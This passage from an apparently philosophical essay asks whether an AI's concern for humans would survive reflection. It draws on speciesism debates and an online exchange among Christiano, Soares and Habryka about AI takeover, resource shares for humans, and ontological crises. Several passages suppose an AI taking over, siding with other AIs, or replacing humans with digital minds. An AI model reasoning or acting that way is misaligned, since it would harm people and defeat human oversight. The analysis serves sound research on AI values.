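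Williams ends by imagining aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and better than we are at running peaceful societies. They conclude that human prejudices cause instability and should go, or even that this part of the universe would be better without us. Some humans agree on principle, others organize to defend humanity, and Williams asks the reader, "Which side are you on?" He thinks the resisters are relying on loyalty to their species, which he calls an "entirely coherent" ethical idea that we already have.

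He is right about coherence, but loyalty to *one's own* species is agent-relative, so aliens who accepted it would side against us. Williams says we have never had to spell the idea out because no other creature on Earth could be moved by it and apply it differently. An AI might be such a creature. Williams does not discuss AI, but his account implies that an AI that learned from us to be loyal to its own kind could end up loyal to other AIs. To protect people, it would need the Martian's preference for humans.

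Kagan thinks that most of us don't favor humans as such. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a report of one of his lectures, gives the example of Superman, whom nobody thinks less important for belonging to another species. Kagan thinks we give extra weight to persons, meaning rational, self-aware beings, and to those who could have been persons, a group that includes many humans with severe brain damage.

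Both halves of this view have critics. DeGrazia compares someone who could have been a person to a kicker who misses a field goal he might have made. In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan (2015) doubts that a person could have come into existence with an organism that lacked the genes for a suitable brain. If he is right, some impaired humans could never have been persons and would fall outside Kagan's protection. Kagan is not confident that his view can be defended. *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (2025) maintains that speciesism is as common as animal ethicists have usually assumed.

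An AI that shared Kagan's view would care about us even though it isn't human. But it would care in the same way about any rational, self-aware AI, and such AIs could soon far outnumber us.

### How little kindness would be enough?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in an essay that an AI will not adopt cosmopolitan values merely by becoming intelligent. He means the wish that all sorts of beings, including very strange ones, should flourish. He thinks humans happened to inherit this wish.

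Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did not dispute that claim. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. But he objected to the idea that an AI would care so little about us that it would kill everyone for a trivial gain. For this argument, he defined "kindness" as caring that whatever weak agents happen to exist get what they want. He measured it informally, by the share of resources an agent would devote to this or by how heavily it weighs this preference against its others.

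Christiano thinks that humans collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources in this way. We care a little about what actual cows want, and would not be satisfied by replacing them with better cow-shaped objects. He sees no good reason to expect AIs to be a million times less kind than that:

- The one kind of intelligent mind we have observed turned out to be slightly kind.
- An agent with many unrelated preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind.
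- Such a small expense is hardly a disadvantage, so selection would not remove it.
- Developers train AIs to imitate people and to behave kindly toward them, which seems at least as likely to produce kindness as anything in human evolution.

The Earth intercepts slightly less than half a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that would give up a billionth of that output could leave us all our daylight. An AI that would give up only a trillionth would need to control about 450 similar stars before that share equaled the sunlight the Earth receives. Christiano doesn't make this calculation, but it fits his remark that at a billionth he doesn't think humans would have to die at all. At a trillionth, he thinks it becomes important whether we count as surviving if the AI only stores our brains as data and runs them later.

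A small preference doesn't always buy a small share, however. Suppose an AI gives human welfare a weight of w and its other goals a weight of 1 − w, and spends a share h of its resources on humans. These formulas are only an illustration, and neither side in the exchange uses them:

| How resources turn into value | The AI's utility | Best share for humans if w is a trillionth |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra unit does as much good as the last | wh + (1 − w)(1 − h) | Nothing |
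| Each extra unit does less good than the last | w ln h + (1 − w) ln(1 − h) | A trillionth |

Both agents satisfy the axioms. Christiano's two measures of kindness, the share and the weight, agree for the second agent but not for the first. His argument from many unrelated preferences therefore works only if the AI is like the second agent, or if it divides resources among its preferences as a committee might divide them among its members.

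Soares granted that a trillionth of an AI's resources might be enough if the AI used them in exactly the right way, but he thought there were too many wrong ways. An AI might grant people's wishes, and only the most careful would survive. It might have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences meant making the baby grow up. Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might spend $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. So a preference for giving weak agents what they want may end up with no resources if the AI holds a slightly different preference more strongly.

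Christiano answered that a normal person who learns that some creatures hate the help on offer will try to help them differently. Respecting others usually includes leaving them some room to run their own lives, and an AI could see that people don't want to be killed without having a complete theory of what they ideally want. He seems right about this last point, since almost any reading of human preferences would include it. Soares moved a little toward Christiano's view, thinking it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people around and reshape them. He remained a pessimist, and in 2025 he and Yudkowsky published a book arguing that building a superintelligence would kill everyone.

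### Why reflection might dissolve it

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the LessWrong forum, gave a different reason for pessimism in the same thread. He thought it unlikely but possible that an AI of roughly human ability would care about existing people. Even if it did, he expected that concern not to last once the AI had become much more powerful and thought much harder about what it wanted.

One of his reasons is that caring especially about the beings who happen to exist may look like mere status quo bias. Many more minds could exist, and some would be more appealing. Habryka thinks he would more likely than not end up giving no special consideration to those who happened to be alive in 2022. Another reason is that an AI that cares about something human-like may find humans poor examples of it. If it learned its ideal from human writing, for instance, it might prefer a mind that produced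 such writing better than any human does.

Habryka's most general reason is that he suspects "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences", the concepts in the simple-sounding principle "respect the preferences of existing weak agents", are all confused ideas that a wiser mind would replace. He compares them to gods. Someone from an earlier age might be shocked that we do nothing for the gods in the sky, but we don't feel that we have become callous, because we no longer believe those gods exist. Different minds could revise "kindness" in so many directions that he expects even other people's versions to diverge from his own.

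Christiano described the predicted endpoint as "impartial" optimization because it treats existing creatures the same as those not yet created. He said this attitude is rare outside utilitarianism, and he didn't believe that humans who had time to reflect would give up 99% of their kindness to existing agents. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, agreed. He could imagine letting copies of himself stop existing to free resources for something better, because he would consent to it. But he thought he would still want to keep alive people who preferred to live.

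Another participant pointed out that an agent can decline to go through with a process of reflection if it foresees a result it finds horrifying. An AI that starts with even a little kindness would try to steer its own development toward something recognizably kind. This is a good answer if the AI can foresee the result. It helps less if each step seems like an improvement and only the overall change would have horrified the AI at the start, as Habryka's comparison with gods suggests.

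### When the object of a value disappears

Peter de Blanc called this kind of problem an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper. An agent states its goal in terms of one model of the world, then adopts a better model that doesn't contain those terms. Wei Dai's example is a robot that collects spare change around the house. Its utility function refers to coins. When someone upgrades its model of the world to particle physics, in which nothing is labeled "coin", the function can no longer assign a value to anything.

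De Blanc proposed that the agent translate its goal by matching states of the new model with the states of the old one that behave most like them. This should work for coins, because some arrangements of particles behave very much like coins. But if several translations fit about equally well, the agent has to choose one, and the expected-utility axioms don't determine which one, because it could rank the new outcomes coherently under any of them. An agent could therefore be coherent both before and after the crisis, yet protect something very different afterward.

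Whether concern for humans would survive depends on how the agent specifies its object. None of the authors in the exchange compares the following four possibilities, so the table's entries are inferences from their arguments and from the earlier cases of Vera and the Martian:

| What the AI cares about | Coherent? | Do copies and successors agree? | What could become undefined? |
|---|---|---|---|
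| These living people | Yes | Yes | Whether a copied or altered person is still the same one |
| The human species | Yes | Yes | Who counts as human |
| "My makers" | Yes, for one agent at a time | Copies usually do, successors may not | What counts as making an AI |
| Any sentient being | Yes | Yes | What sentience is |

An AI could have a list of everyone now alive and give each of them extra weight. This is named partiality, and every copy of the AI would favor the same people. It is also the hardest form of care for humans to satisfy with a substitute, because a more appealing mind would not be on the list. But if someone copies the people on the list, it may be unclear whether the copies count as them. Soares reports that most people he meets doubt that a computer simulation of their brain would be them, so an AI that scanned Tom and then destroyed his body might think it had preserved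 him while his mother thought it had killed him. The list also leaves out Tom's future children, though the AI might protect them because Tom would want it to.

The Martian's preference is for *the human species*, including future generations. An AI could satisfy it by keeping a small population in comfort, even if almost everyone now alive died. The boundaries of the species are also uncertain. Murphy, in *Species and Speciesism*, notes that most philosophers of biology understand species membership very differently from how many animal ethicists seem to have assumed. A heavily altered descendant of ours might count as human if species are branches of a family tree, but might not if they are clusters of similar organisms. In the second case, an AI that preferred typical members of a cluster could start to "improve" us.

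Care for *my makers* is indexical. If someone copies the AI's files, both copies have the same makers, so they still agree. But suppose the AI builds a successor and gives it the same value in the same words. The successor's maker is the AI, so the successor will look after the AI and has no reason to look after us. An AI that wanted to protect its own makers would foresee this and replace "my makers" with a fixed description, as Vera could before the clinic copied her. It would then have to decide whom to describe. The engineers who trained it, the company's shareholders and the millions of people who wrote its training text all have some claim to have made it.

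An AI could care about *any sentient being*. Its copies and successors would share this value, and it doesn't favor one species. A better theory of the mind could still undermine it by showing that "sentience" covers several properties that don't always occur together. Some humans and animals might then count for more than others, or not at all. The value also gives humans no special status, so if the AI's own copies are sentient, our share of its concern shrinks every time it copies itself.

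### Does wider concern protect people?

Some people hope that care for humans would survive reflection. *Moral patienthood*, an undated video script, argues that AIs with a general instinct to care for all sentient beings would be much more likely to care about humans, even after they had far surpassed us. It quotes the investor Jaan Tallinn, who hopes that "mercy towards other species" might by symmetry improve our own chances. The script proposes studying how AIs reason about animals now, for example when someone asks for a chicken recipe. The argument is plausible for cruelty and neglect, since our suffering would count too. But the script presents no experiment, and an AI can care about all suffering and still want to use our resources for other beings.

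An AI whose concern extended beyond humans could treat them as one use of resources among many. Suppose the energy that keeps one human alive could support a thousand equally happy digital minds. An AI that wanted as much happiness as possible would replace the human with the digital minds, even if it gave humans ten times the weight of other minds. It would keep the human only if that weight were above a thousand.

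The conclusion needs more than impartiality, though. Harsanyi's theorem and the rule of anonymity, as presented earlier, apply to a fixed group of people, so they don't settle whether creating a happy mind can make up for killing someone who already exists. An AI could treat everyone alive equally and still refuse that exchange, on the grounds that a person it kills loses a great deal while a mind it never creates loses nothing. None of the participants draws this distinction in quite these terms, but it seems to be what divides Habryka from Christiano. Habryka expects a reflective mind to drop the special status of those who already exist, which goes further than dropping the special status of humans.

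Attachment to particular beings could block both steps. Tom's mother did not derive her love for Tom from a principle about sons, so a flaw in the principle doesn't require her to stop loving him. Chappell's parent, who loves an actual child, could refuse to follow Hare's morphing sequence to a happier child for much the same reason. If an AI cared about people in this way, learning that better minds were possible would give it no reason to stop.

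It is uncertain whether training could produce such an attachment. In a later discussion of the exchange, one commenter argued that people learned to care well for one another because those who were badly cared for could complain, resist and force changes over many generations. On this view, an AI would have had far less of this correction, and would probably care about us more in the way we care about animals or foreign cultures. Another commenter thought that competition among AIs would gradually eliminate any small concern that required them to give something up, whatever they thought of it on reflection. Christiano's point that such a concern requires giving up almost nothing is a partial answer, but even a tiny disadvantage can matter if selection continues for long enough.

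### Where the pressure to generalize comes from

Each argument for widening the AI's concern requires it to justify a boundary. Singer asks why species should matter, and Habryka suspects that the accident of being alive in 2022 should not. These are reasonable challenges, but an agent can leave them unanswered without breaking any of the four axioms. *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense* sets a stricter requirement, that a feature can justify discriminating only on the basis of that feature. If humans matter more because they are intelligent, for instance, we should favor intelligent beings and not humans. This is a rule about good reasons, and breaking it does not expose an agent to a money pump.

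Two AIs could both give humans ten times the weight of other beings and respond differently to reflection, while both remain coherent. The first has no other preference that bears on the weighting, so it would keep the extra weight, and could freeze it to make sure. The second also prefers not to act on any distinction it can't justify. If its two preferences conflict, it must give up some of one to satisfy the other. It will move toward equal weights if the wish for justification is stronger, or keep favoring humans without a justification if its attachment to them is stronger.

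People who have reflected on whether to favor humans have reached different conclusions. Jaquet reports that most animal ethicists now reject speciesism, which is some evidence that people who think hard about it tend to abandon it. But people who already care about animals are more likely to enter that field. Williams and Grau considered the same arguments and still favored humans, though they also wanted people to treat animals better. Most people still treat animals in ways they would never treat humans, but few have examined the question closely enough for this to show what they would conclude on reflection.

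An AI trained on human writing will encounter both attitudes, often in the same author. GPT-4o's exchange rates between the lives of people in different countries suggest that a model can pick up preferences its developers would not defend, but those experiments did not prompt it to justify the rates and then choose again. Such a test would show whether the model revises the rates when its reasons don't support them or produces new reasons to keep them.
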